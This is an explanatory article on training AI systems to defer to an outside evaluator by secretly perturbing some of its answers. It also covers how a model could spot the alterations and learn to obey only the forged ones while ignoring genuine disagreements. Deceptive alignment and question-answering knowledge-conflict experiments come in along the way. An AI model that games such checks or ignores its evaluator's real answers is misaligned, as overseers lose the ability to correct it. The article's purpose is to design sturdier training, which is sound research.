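# How capable models could detect synthetic perturbations of evaluator answers

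## Why trainers would alter an evaluator's answers

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. In one family of proposals, a system gets its standard of good and bad from an outside evaluator, which may be a person, a panel or a program. When the system has to choose between plans, it asks the evaluator and acts on the answer. People can then inspect and change the standard, and designers do not have to write human values down as a formula.

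After seeing enough of the evaluator's answers, such a system can learn to predict them. It can then do well either by acting on the evaluator's answer or by ignoring it and acting on its own prediction, which is its proxy. While the prediction matches the answer, both approaches produce the same results. Trainers can make the two differ by altering some of the answers and rewarding the system for following the altered ones. This works less well if the system learns to recognise the alterations.

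### Consulting and guessing

A trainee cook makes soup in a restaurant. The head chef tastes each pot, writes the right amount of salt on a slip and leaves it in a box by the stove. The trainee should open the box and follow the slip. After some weeks she can guess the amount, and the owner, who sees only the finished soup, can't tell whether she still opens the box.

This matters when the guess is wrong, for instance because the chef has changed his mind or the dish is new. It matters more for an AI system that searches through thousands of plans for the one its proxy rates highest. Errors in a plan's favour raise its ranking, so the system tends to find plans that the proxy overrates, and it needs the real answer more as it searches harder.

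Ordinary training does little to encourage reading the slip instead of guessing what it says. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, a program gives the model's behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the trainee's guess matches the slip on 990 pots out of 1,000. Reading every slip earns 1,000 rewards and guessing earns 990. The gap narrows as the guesses improve, and any penalty for time spent reading can make guessing score higher.

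Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrated the general problem with a maze. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either. In another of their examples, which is closer to the trainee's case, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is button presses and an agent whose goal is lamplight will both press as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training selects on behaviour, and the two agents behave identically.

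### A design that asks people for its values

On 7 September 2021, a user of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI safety, posted a concrete design for a system that consults. The user, Chantiel, titled the post *Alignment via manually implementing the utility function*. LessWrong lists it on its *Outer Alignment* page. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward that captures human preferences. Getting a system to aim at any specified objective is a separate problem, called inner alignment.

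If a function doesn't work, a programmer can set a breakpoint that halts the program whenever it reaches that function, then work out a sensible value by hand, type it in and let the program continue. Chantiel applies this trick to an AI system's utility function, the part that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The function pauses, sends a person a description of a possible world, and returns whatever number the person gives.

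Because people answer slowly, the system uses the answers it already has to learn fast approximations of the utility function, which serve as a proxy. It searches for plans that score well on these approximations, sends the outcome of a promising plan to the people, and uses their reply to correct the approximations. It also asks them when it is especially unsure, and designers could make it ask about any high-impact outcome.

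Chantiel, in *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*, accepted that the design needs a high degree of interpretability, meaning people can read the system's internal representations. Charlie Steiner, another user, replied that the system must also have learned the right concepts. A program that plays Go represents only positions on a board, and even a weak player can label the obviously won ones. An agent in the real world starts from raw sensor data and builds whatever representations are useful to it, and people may not know how to value any of them.

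Another objection in the discussion was that the system has to compress a whole future into a short description. A description can earn a high mark because the plan is good or because it leaves out the bad parts. Chantiel proposed letting people refuse to answer. For example, a person could decline to evaluate "The AI makes a ton of paperclips" because it leaves open whether the Earth survives. This helps when the person notices the gap, but a persuasive description may hide it.

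For deference, it matters why a system consults people. Chantiel's system does so because its search algorithm contains an instruction to consult them, which Chantiel counts as a degree of hard-coded corrigibility (openness to correction). A large neural network has no such line of code. Designers can give it a tool for asking, or put the evaluator's answer in its input, but parameters set by training determine how the answer affects what the network does. Training would therefore have to create the deference that Chantiel could write into the algorithm.

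### Building an objective in, modelling it, pointing to it

Hubinger and colleagues offer a vocabulary for what training might create instead. Their subject is the learned model that itself searches for options scoring high on some internal objective. They call the criterion by which training selects models the base objective, and the criterion that the resulting model uses the mesa-objective. Information about the base objective can enter a model in three ways:

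- **Internalising.** Training adjusts the model's own objective until it matches the base objective. The trainee comes to like her soup exactly as salty as the chef does.
- **Modelling.** The model holds accurate information about the base objective among its beliefs about the world, while it pursues something else. The trainee knows the chef's taste as a fact about the chef.
- **Pointing.** The information stays among the model's beliefs, and training changes the model's objective so that it refers to that information. The trainee's aim is to salt the soup as the chef wants it, whatever that turns out to be.

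Hubinger and colleagues worry most about modelling without either of the others. A model that understands that training is selecting it, and expects the selection to end, has a reason to behave well until then, which they call deceptive alignment. They also argue that deceptive alignment may hinder pointing. A model needs some representation of the base objective before its own objective can point to it, but by then it may already be deceptive, and a deceptive model performs so well that training has little left to correct. This last step is open to dispute, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can change all of them, and it is not obvious why it should preserve a wrong objective instead of repairing it.

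Of the three, pointing comes closest to consulting an evaluator, but it can still fall short because the model points to its own belief about what the objective is. If the objective is to do as the evaluator answers, that belief may be only the proxy. A trainee who sincerely wants to salt the soup as the chef would like it can follow the proxy for years without opening the box to read the chef's slip. Deference in the sense needed here requires a pointer to the evaluator's actual answer.

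TurnTrout (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, described inner alignment to a grading procedure as "unnecessary, very hard, and anti-natural", and considered approaches that aim an agent at a robust grading scheme doomed. The objection is to aligning an agent precisely and exclusively to a grade. It applies most strongly to a system that cares only about the evaluator's mark, because such a system has a strong incentive to describe its plans attractively, and less to one that consults an evaluator on some of its decisions and has other restraints.

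### The perturbation scheme

The perturbation scheme breaks the agreement between proxy and answer on purpose. An episode of training runs as follows:

1. The model meets a choice and sends the evaluator a query.
2. The evaluator gives a genuine answer.
3. In a small share of episodes, which trainers pick at random, they replace the answer with a different one. The model receives this perturbed answer in the place where a genuine one would stand, with no notice of the change.
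4. The model acts, and the trainers reward it for acting on the answer it received, altered or not.

Trainers have to run the altered episodes where a bad action does no harm. In the restaurant example, the owner opens the box before the trainee arrives. On some mornings he replaces a slip that calls for two spoons of salt with one that calls for three, and pays the trainee a bonus if the soup contains three. The soup is too salty, so he pours it away instead of serving it.

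Suppose the owner swaps 100 of the 1,000 slips, always for an amount that differs from the trainee's guess. She still earns 1,000 bonuses if she follows every slip, but only about 891 if she always guesses, because she loses the 100 swapped pots and about 9 of the other 900. The gap between following the slips and guessing has grown from 10 pots to 109. This larger gap creates strong training pressure towards the deferring policy, which is to act on whatever answer the evaluator supplies.

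The trainee can earn most of that difference more easily if she notices that some slips are in the owner's handwriting. She follows those slips and salts all the other pots by guesswork. This is the conditional policy, which acts on the supplied answer only when a perturbation seems likely and on the proxy otherwise. She collects the bonus on all 100 swapped pots and misses it only on the 9 pots where the chef's own slip differs from her guess, so she earns 991. The deferring policy earns only 9 more, about the same small lead it had before anyone swapped a slip.

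She now obeys the forged slips and ignores the chef's, which is the reverse of what the owner wanted. She didn't need to be cunning to learn this habit, because following a forged slip earned her a bonus and reading a real one hardly ever made a difference. The 9 pots she misses are genuine disagreements, meaning unaltered answers that differ from the proxy, and these are the reason for having an evaluator. Recognition is therefore harmful when the model can tell altered answers from genuine disagreements. A trainee who follows every slip that surprises her, whoever wrote it, still defers to the chef in the cases that matter.

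### Kinds of tell

A tell is any feature that lets a model recognise perturbed answers better than chance. Tells can be in the answer itself (content tells) or in the surrounding episode (context tells).

The most obvious sign in an altered answer's content is an implausible entity. For example, the slip might list a spice that does not exist, or a program that swaps names at random might answer a question about a novelist with the name of a river. The model needs to know almost nothing about the subject to notice the error.

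An answer can also name something ordinary but conflict with what the model knows, such as a slip that asks for nine spoons of salt in one bowl or an answer that places Paris in Italy. A model's stored knowledge is what it learned in training and can recall without being shown it. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. Stored knowledge is about the world, while the proxy is about the evaluator. Three spoons instead of two may contradict the trainee's guess about the chef without contradicting anything she knows about soup. Trainers have more room for such changes in answers about taste or priorities than in answers about facts, and the more facts a model knows, the more of them a false answer can contradict.

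Artefacts of generation are traces of how someone made the replacement, such as the owner's handwriting. If a language model writes the altered answers and people write the genuine ones, the two sets may differ in length, vocabulary or layout, even when every altered answer is plausible and contradicts nothing.

Context tells can reveal an alteration even when the answer has no flaw. The owner might stand by the stove with a notebook on the mornings when he has swapped a slip, or swap slips only for practice pots that no guest will eat. In an AI system, the task may look contrived or the consequences may plainly be unreal. Trainers need to keep altered episodes harmless, but the model may notice that they are harmless and use this as a clue. Trainers can reduce the problem by collecting genuine answers in the same harmless setting, though the model might then learn to defer only in that setting.

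The difference between the probability distributions of altered and genuine episodes limits how well any of these features can reveal an alteration. Total variation distance measures this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, no detector can beat chance, however capable the model. A perfect detector exists if the distance is 1, although a particular model may not have learned it.

### Ignoring an answer and not asking for one

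A model can fail to defer in two ways. It can read the evaluator's answer and act on its proxy anyway, or it can decide beforehand not to ask. In the first case, both content tells and context tells can guide it. In the second, it has no answer to read, so only context tells can help it decide whether to ask.

Querying an evaluator usually takes time, because Chantiel's evaluators are people who answer slowly, and even a program needs time and computing power. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can reduce a model's computation by giving it proxies for the base objective that are faster to compute, and that a penalty on computing time may favour such a model even if it performs somewhat worse. A model with a good proxy is under the same pressure to save computation on every query. If a tell in the context reliably marked the altered episodes, the model could query the evaluator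 in those and skip the query in the rest.

Trainers can remove the model's choice of whether to ask the evaluator by placing an answer in its input every time. The model can then inspect an answer in every episode, so the altered answers must withstand inspection. If trainers leave the choice to the model, they must prepare an answer even for the queries it never sends and score its action against that answer, or skipping will carry no penalty. Hiding signs of alteration in the text does not make such a model ask. An experiment that gives a model a false passage therefore measures whether the model accepts what it reads, not whether it would have asked.

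## When spotting an alteration undermines deference

In the restaurant, the trainee who recognises the owner's handwriting earns almost as much as one who follows every slip. The size of the gap depends on how good her guesses are and how well she tells a forged slip from a real one. The calculation below, which is this reference's own, works out the gap from four quantities, each a share between 0 and 1:

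- *e* is the share of answers that the trainers perturb.
- *a* is the proxy's agreement with genuine answers.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of perturbed answers that the model flags as altered.
- *f* is the share of genuine disagreements that the model also flags.

The model earns 1 if it acts on the answer it received and 0 if it doesn't. A perturbed answer always differs from the proxy.

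### What each policy loses in training

The deferring policy acts on every answer and loses nothing. The conditional policy loses a reward whenever it fails to flag an answer that differs from its proxy. That answer may be a genuine disagreement, which happens on a share (1 − e)(1 − a)(1 − f) of queries, or a perturbed answer, which happens on a share e(1 − d). Genuine answers that agree with the proxy cost it nothing, because both routes lead to the same action. Relative to deferring, then:

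Loss of the conditional policy = (1 − e)(1 − a)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Loss of the proxy alone = (1 − e)(1 − a) + e

In the trainee's example, *e* is 0.1, *a* is 0.99, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0. Her loss is 0.009, or 9 pots in 1,000.

In a less tidy case, *e* is 0.1, *a* is 0.98, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.1. The conditional policy loses 0.0162 on genuine disagreements and 0.005 on perturbed answers, about 0.021 in all. The proxy alone loses 0.118, but would lose only 0.02 if no answers were perturbed.

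Now suppose that trainers deploy the model and stop altering answers, and the evaluator's views change so that they differ from the proxy on 30% of queries. The conditional policy flags a tenth of these and disregards the evaluator on the rest, which make up 27% of all queries. The proxy alone disregards the evaluator on 30%. So although the conditional policy looked far better than guessing in training, it is barely more deferential in deployment.

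If *a* and *d* were both 1, the conditional policy would lose nothing in training, and reward could not distinguish it from deference. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such ties in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is about training a system to report its beliefs honestly, but this lemma covers goals of any kind. If two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training but sharply different ones elsewhere, a training procedure that can return any system that performs optimally in training may return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. In their example, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to predict correctness or to predict what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to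 notice.

The lemma does not strictly apply, because a loss of 0.021 is not a tie. Unlimited training with no other pressures would produce deference, but real training is finite and noisy, and a 2% difference may be too small to determine which policy it produces.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every sufficiently capable system in their framework learns to simulate the evaluator, mistakes included. The perturbation scheme has a similar problem. If the owner always adds one spoon on Mondays, the trainee can predict the forged slips too and collect the bonus without opening the box. The assumption that perturbed answers differ from the proxy therefore holds only if trainers choose alterations that the model can't predict.

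### Noticing a disagreement does no harm

A trainee who follows every slip that surprises her still defers to the chef. If a detector flags every answer that differs from the proxy, *d* and *f* in the formula are both 1. The conditional policy then loses nothing in training and disregards no answer in deployment.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes a roughly parallel experiment. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards them for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it at test time, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Other agents, trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, pursued it far more often at test time. Raising that share helped further.

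An agent can easily see when a coin is in an odd place, so it could have learned to go right unless the coin is somewhere else. That rule would still have collected the coins at test time, because the odd placements in training looked just like those in the test. The result is encouraging for small values of *e*, but only where the training exceptions are indistinguishable from the cases that matter later. It also concerns small networks steering towards an object on a screen, which is very different from a language model deciding whether to accept someone's judgement.

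Harm requires *d* to be high while *f* is low. Trainers who audit their alterations should therefore compare them only with genuine answers that disagree with the proxy. In the example, every perturbed answer differs from the proxy, but only 2% of genuine answers do. A detector that flags every disagreement would separate perturbed answers from genuine ones almost perfectly, but it is harmless because it flags genuine disagreements too.

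### How matching limits the damage

*d* can exceed *f* by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of perturbed episodes and genuine disagreements. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of possible episodes, between the probability that a perturbed episode falls in the set and the probability that a genuine disagreement does. When the possible episodes are countable, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each episode.

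Suppose that 50% of forged slips and 45% of the chef's surprising slips ask for a whole number of spoons, and that the slips differ in no other way. The distance is 0.05. A trainee who flags whole numbers catches half the forgeries but also flags 45% of the genuine surprises.

The episodes that a model flags form such a set. Perturbed episodes fall in it with probability *d* and genuine disagreements with probability *f*, so d − f can be no larger than the distance. Since 1 − f equals (1 − d) + (d − f), it follows that:

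1 − f ≤ (1 − d) + total variation distance

The left side is the share of genuine disagreements that the model ignores. On the right, 1 − d is the share of perturbed answers that it ignores, and training penalises this directly. If the distance is small, a model that follows nearly all the perturbed answers must also follow nearly all the genuine disagreements. This holds for every detector, however capable the model, and a similar bound applies to software for recognising machine-written text.

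In the example, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.1, so the distance must be at least 0.85. If trainers improve the alterations until the distance is 0.05 and the model still follows 95% of them, it ignores at most 10% of genuine disagreements. If agreement falls to 0.70 in deployment, the model ignores the evaluator on at most 3% of queries, compared with 27% with the original alterations.

| Policy | *d* | *f* | Loss in training | Queries on which it disregards the evaluator in deployment |
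|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring | – | – | 0 | 0% |
| Conditional, flags every disagreement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Conditional, distance 0.05 | 0.95 | at least 0.90 | at most 0.007 | at most 3% |
| Conditional, reliable tell | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 27% |
| Proxy alone | – | – | 0.118 | 30% |

The 3% figure assumes that the disagreements in deployment, and the contexts in which they arise, resemble the ones that the trainers matched. Trainers can't fully check this. A fall in agreement from 0.98 to 0.70 suggests that something has changed, as if the chef who used to correct recipes by half a spoon here and there now had a new menu. A distance of 0.5 between the old and new disagreements would raise the bound by the same amount, from 10% of disagreements to 60%, or 18% of all queries. The actual figure may be much lower, because the model may also flag drastic corrections, but the bound no longer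 guarantees that.

Measuring the distance is also difficult. Trainers can build a detector, and the distance is at least the gap between its *d* and its *f*. A detector's failure is only weak evidence that the distance is small, because a better detector may succeed.

### Is copying easier than detecting?

A sceptic can object that the conditional policy is too elaborate, because it needs a proxy, a detector and a switch between them. Copying the supplied answer is a simpler rule and earns the highest reward. Training tends to find simple rules, so it should find copying.

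One reason to take this seriously is Hubinger and colleagues' argument that an objective is hard to encode in a model when information about it can't easily be inferred from the model's input. Early humans could not observe DNA, so caring about their genes directly would have required a built-in account of genetics, whereas they experienced food and pain directly. The evaluator's answer is in the model's input, so following it is about as easy to encode as an objective can be.

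Agents also learn to follow outside sources without being explicitly rewarded for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting locations in the correct order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters then paired it with an anti-expert, which visited the locations in the worst possible order, the agent followed that too. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its rewards as they came in.

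The agent deferred stubbornly, but it relied on the partner to find the order and then remembered that order for the rest of the episode, which suggests that it had no good guess of its own. A model in the perturbation scheme starts with a good guess. *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how readily an agent learns to copy when it has no competing proxy, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent has a proxy that is right 98% of the time.

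The evidence from language models is mixed. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) examines questions whose premises contradict what a model learned in training, and whose correct answers require combining the premise with stored knowledge. It reports that models sometimes ignore the context and sometimes rely on it too heavily, and that both failures persist across prompting strategies and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Relying too heavily on the context fits the sceptic's view that copying is easy for models, but ignoring it shows that a model may set aside what it reads even when a rule as simple as copying is available.

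So the objection has force where answers cost nothing to use and the model has no strong guess. It weakens as either condition fails.

### What consulting costs

The claim that deference earns the most reward holds only if consulting carries no penalty. Suppose each query reduces the reward by *c*, perhaps through a penalty on time or computation. The deferring policy loses *c* on every query, but the conditional policy can avoid that loss on queries it doesn't flag, if it can judge from the context beforehand that an alteration is unlikely.

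With the example's figures, the conditional policy consults on 0.095 of queries because of perturbed answers and on 0.0018 because of genuine disagreements, for a total of 0.0968. This assumes that there are no false alarms where the evaluator would have agreed, and that detection reduces the reward by almost nothing. Compared with deference, the policy avoids losing *c* on the remaining 0.9032 of queries but gives up 0.0212 in rewards, so the two break even when *c* is 0.0212 divided by 0.9032, or about 0.023. If each consultation reduces the reward at stake by more than 2.3%, the conditional policy earns more than deference, and training favours it.

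The assumption about false alarms is generous, because a model that hasn't yet seen the answer can hardly predict whether it will agree. But if the model also flags a tenth of the agreeing cases, the threshold rises only to 0.026.

When training uses no perturbed answers, guessing beats consulting once the penalty per query exceeds 0.02. Perturbing a tenth of the answers raises that threshold to 0.118 if the model can only consult always or never. A good tell in the context lowers it to 0.023, so the trainers gain almost nothing from the perturbations.

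The same threshold follows from a rule in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Under that rule, a model should ask an expert when its confidence in its own answer is below the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for asking. In the perturbation scheme, the supplied answer always counts as right, so the expert's accuracy is 1. The proxy is wrong on about 2.3% of unflagged queries, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is below that.

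Models may not respond to such a threshold. You et al. gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, each worth 1 point if answered correctly. The models could consult an expert, and the prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting it. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Raising the waiting penalty from 0 to 0.1 points made four of the models consult the expert more often, by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

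This is not reassuring, because the models had no training on these payoffs, whereas the perturbation scheme consists of training. You et al. also fine-tuned three of the smaller models on the consultation task. Regret, the points lost through poor choices between answering and asking, fell by 59% to 87% on new questions within the range of costs and accuracies used in training. The trained models became less consistent across conditions that should have led to the same choice, so they had learned only an approximation of the rule. Still, training made them much better at asking only when it was worthwhile, which is the skill the conditional policy needs.

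The experiment differs from the scheme in three ways. The prompts stated the penalties in words, the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and nobody altered the expert's answers. A model may learn more slowly from a penalty that is applied only through the reward, and experiments that penalize models for calling tools come closer to that case.

The threshold seldom matters if trainers always include the evaluator's answer in the input, because reading a short answer takes very little computation.

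### A proxy that is there before training starts

A language model goes through pretraining before it encounters the perturbation scheme. In this first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about what people approve of. It can therefore probably guess many of an evaluator's answers before seeing any of them.

Hubinger and colleagues expect models to become competent at proxies first in any case, and perhaps better aligned later. Training improves a model by small local steps, and a step helps only if the parts it depends on already exist. Pursuing a proxy depends on fewer parts than pursuing the real objective.

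In the example, a model that starts from its proxy loses 0.118. It recovers about 0.097 of that by learning an exception for answers that look altered, and the remaining 0.021 by learning to defer in general. If it learns the exception first, most of the training pressure is gone before it learns to follow genuine disagreements.

However, the model also has to learn to detect perturbations. Early in training, each perturbed answer rewards the model for using what it reads, and the other 90% of episodes don't discourage copying, because copying is correct there too. The model could learn to defer in general before it learns to recognize any sign of alteration. The outcome probably depends on how conspicuous those signs are, which is a reason to remove the crude ones even if subtle ones remain.

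The size of the alterations may also matter. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, and made the region larger for successive agents. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few coins in quite different places had a large effect.

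One plausible reading is that small departures leave a proxy nearly right and teach the agent little. This creates a trade-off for the perturbation scheme. If a slip differs from the trainee's guess by a pinch of salt, she has little reason to stop guessing, but if it differs by several spoons, it is easier to recognise as a forgery. The calculation above leaves out this trade-off because it scores every action as either right or wrong.

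Hubinger and colleagues argue that for every objective easier to reach than the intended one, training would have to include some situation where the two conflict and the model has an incentive to follow the intended one. Perturbed answers provide this for the plain proxy, but not for the rule "follow the answer when it is in the owner's handwriting". Only genuine disagreements, or alterations that the handwriting doesn't reveal, count against that rule. Each additional sign of alteration allows another rule of this kind.

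### The experiments closest to a direct test

A direct test would train one group of models on perturbed answers that contain a sign of the alteration and another group on answers without that sign. The experimenters would then change the evaluator's real views and count how often each group follows the new views. Four searches of a large archive of research preprints found no such experiment, but the searches did not cover forums or the rest of the web, so an informal test may exist.

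*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) offers a close parallel in training. It uses reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks to make models answer from a given passage. For some tasks, it alters facts to contradict common sense and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write passages and questions around them. A model that relies only on stored knowledge gets these questions wrong, just as a model that relies only on its proxy loses the reward for perturbed answers. But success on the altered passages can't establish deference, because a model that trusts a passage only when it looks invented would also succeed.

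*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) provides evidence that models may learn this kind of shortcut. It trains models to answer when a passage contains enough information and to abstain when it doesn't. In one setup, the sufficient passages came from one collection of questions and the insufficient ones from another, so a model could do well by recognising the collection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was trained on questions that need several steps of reasoning, paired with sufficient passages, and on single-step questions, paired with insufficient ones. It then answered too readily on multi-step questions (over-answering score 63.40) and abstained too readily on single-step ones (over-abstention score 61.68), as expected of a model that judges by the type of question and relies too little on the passage.

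Training that showed each question with both kinds of passage gave the best results in most cases. Abstaining differs from ignoring an evaluator, and the collections differed more visibly than careful alterations would, but the method still partly applies. If trainers pair each query with a perturbed answer in some episodes and a genuine one in others, a model can't use the query alone to detect the perturbation, though it could still use the answer's wording.

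## Swapped names and false figures in question answering

The harm a tell can do depends on how well models distinguish altered answers from genuine ones, and much of the evidence on this comes from question answering. To test whether a language model relies on the passage it is given or on its stored knowledge, researchers take a question the model can answer, alter the answer in an accompanying passage, and see which answer the model gives. The altered passage corresponds to the evaluator's perturbed answer, and the model's stored knowledge corresponds to the proxy.

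### Names swapped by a program

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds the name that answers a question and replaces it throughout the accompanying passage. In one example, the question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany" when given the altered passage.

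The program can pick replacements in four ways. The table shows how each might change a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, and the share of passages that human graders found grammatical.

| Method | Replacement | Example | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same kind from the same set of questions | Mary Quant | 84% |
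| Popularity | An entity of the same kind with a chosen number of Wikipedia views | John Wayne | 98% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different kind | the United Nations | 16% |
| Unaltered | – | Saint Peter | 98% |

A detector that checked only grammar would flag 16% of the corpus substitutions and 2% of the unaltered passages, so the total variation distance between the two is at least about 0.14. This estimate is rough because the graders saw only 80 to 100 examples of each kind. The same test would not distinguish popularity substitutions from unaltered passages.

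The researchers tested T5, a Google language model, after training it to answer questions from retrieved passages. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. After training on Natural Questions, a large collection of real search queries, T5 gave the original answer despite the altered passage up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, which covers news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. It also gave many answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute.

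Longpre and colleagues compared conditions using the memorisation ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. On questions that T5 had trained on, or whose answers had occurred in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On these questions, T5 gave the substituted answer more often when it was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It gave the original answer most often, at least 83% of the time, when a name replaced a date or a number. When the answer had never occurred in training, the ratio was much lower and the choice of substitute made less difference.

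An obscure name can therefore reveal an alteration even in a grammatical sentence. Trainers who swap names would do better to pick ones about as well known as those the evaluator normally gives.

### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues then added altered copies of passages to the training data and made the substituted name the correct answer. This is close to the perturbation scheme. The copies were a quarter the size of the original training set, or about a fifth of the enlarged one.

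| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before and after | Accuracy on unaltered passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

T5 almost stopped reverting to its memory, but the conditional policy would produce that result as well as the deferring policy.

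Accuracy on unaltered passages is more informative, because a model that had only learned to follow swapped names would not have improved there. T5 gained 7.1 points on new questions with new answers and 4.4 points on NewsQA. It lost 6 points on the questions it had trained on, where recalling the answer used to help. Both changes are consistent with T5 relying more on reading in general.

This is mildly good news for the scheme. But T5 improved most where it had little stored knowledge that could conflict with the passage, as the ratio of 1.5% before the extra training shows. The experiment did not test the dangerous case, in which a genuine passage contradicts the model's strong guess.

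A model also relies more on the passages it is given if passages were useful in training. T5 ignored altered passages more often after training with less relevant ones. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained with several passages per question.

### Passages written around a false answer

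Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, and that text may still point to the original. Suppose the chef writes "two spoons, because the ham is salty", and the owner changes "two" to "six" but leaves the reason. The trainee can see that the slip makes no sense, even without recognising anyone's handwriting.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested how much this matters. They first had to establish what each model believed, and then built evidence against it:

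1. They asked the model a question without any passage, and had it give an answer with supporting background. They discarded the question if the model said it didn't know.
2. They chose a contrary answer and told ChatGPT to write a passage supporting it from scratch. If the model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for instance, the passage might argue for Jeff Dean.
3. They used another model to check that each passage really supported its answer. In a sample of 200, it was right 99% of the time.
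4. They showed the model its own background text and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, on the grounds that the belief wasn't firm.

For comparison, they also made contrary passages by the older method, swapping the name in the model's own background text. One such passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still gave the capital as Washington. Models mostly kept to their own answers when given such passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. Larger versions of Llama2 and Vicuna did so more often than smaller ones.

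The passages written from scratch had a very different effect. The table shows the share of answers that followed them, excluding "uncertain" answers. PopQA asks for facts about people, places and works, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. For the last column, the model saw one contrary passage and one that supported its own answer.

| Model | PopQA, two contrary passages | StrategyQA, two contrary passages | PopQA, one of each |
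|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.3% | 97.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 87.0% | 34.6% |
| PaLM2 | 84.2% | 81.9% | 43.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 97.7% | 90.5% | 47.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 97.4% | 88.5% | 41.6% |
| Llama2-70B | 97.0% | 88.4% | 41.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.3% | 55.1% | 54.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 95.4% | 67.9% | 48.3% |

Some of the contrary passages were true, because Xie and colleagues used the correct answer as the contrary one when a model's own answer was wrong. Without a passage, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, so before filtering, its set held about as many corrections as falsehoods. If that balance roughly survived the filtering, the 96.3% rate means ChatGPT followed most of the falsehoods, nearly as readily as the corrections. This result is more useful for the perturbation scheme than a high rate on falsehoods alone, because corrections resemble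 genuine disagreements.

The results in the last column are less encouraging, because GPT-4 followed the contrary passage only about a third of the time once it also had a passage supporting its own answer. ChatGPT's rate of following the contrary passage fell from 56.7% to 18.8% when Xie and colleagues cut that passage to its bare answer and left the supporting passage whole. Shortening the supporting passage instead made almost no difference. An evaluator's answer may be just as bare, and a model that reasons before acting can produce its own supporting passage by writing out its prediction.

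Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on newer models with 450 PopQA questions. Each question came after a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the models first gave their own answers and then saw the false sentence presented as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%, and all five models in the study followed the false sentence less often when the fact was better known.

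Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between Longpre's results and Xie's to the coherence of the evidence. In his own experiment, though, the models nearly always followed a lone false sentence that had no supporting detail. An altered answer may therefore not need a persuasive argument, as long as nothing around it contradicts it.

### From slight to absurd

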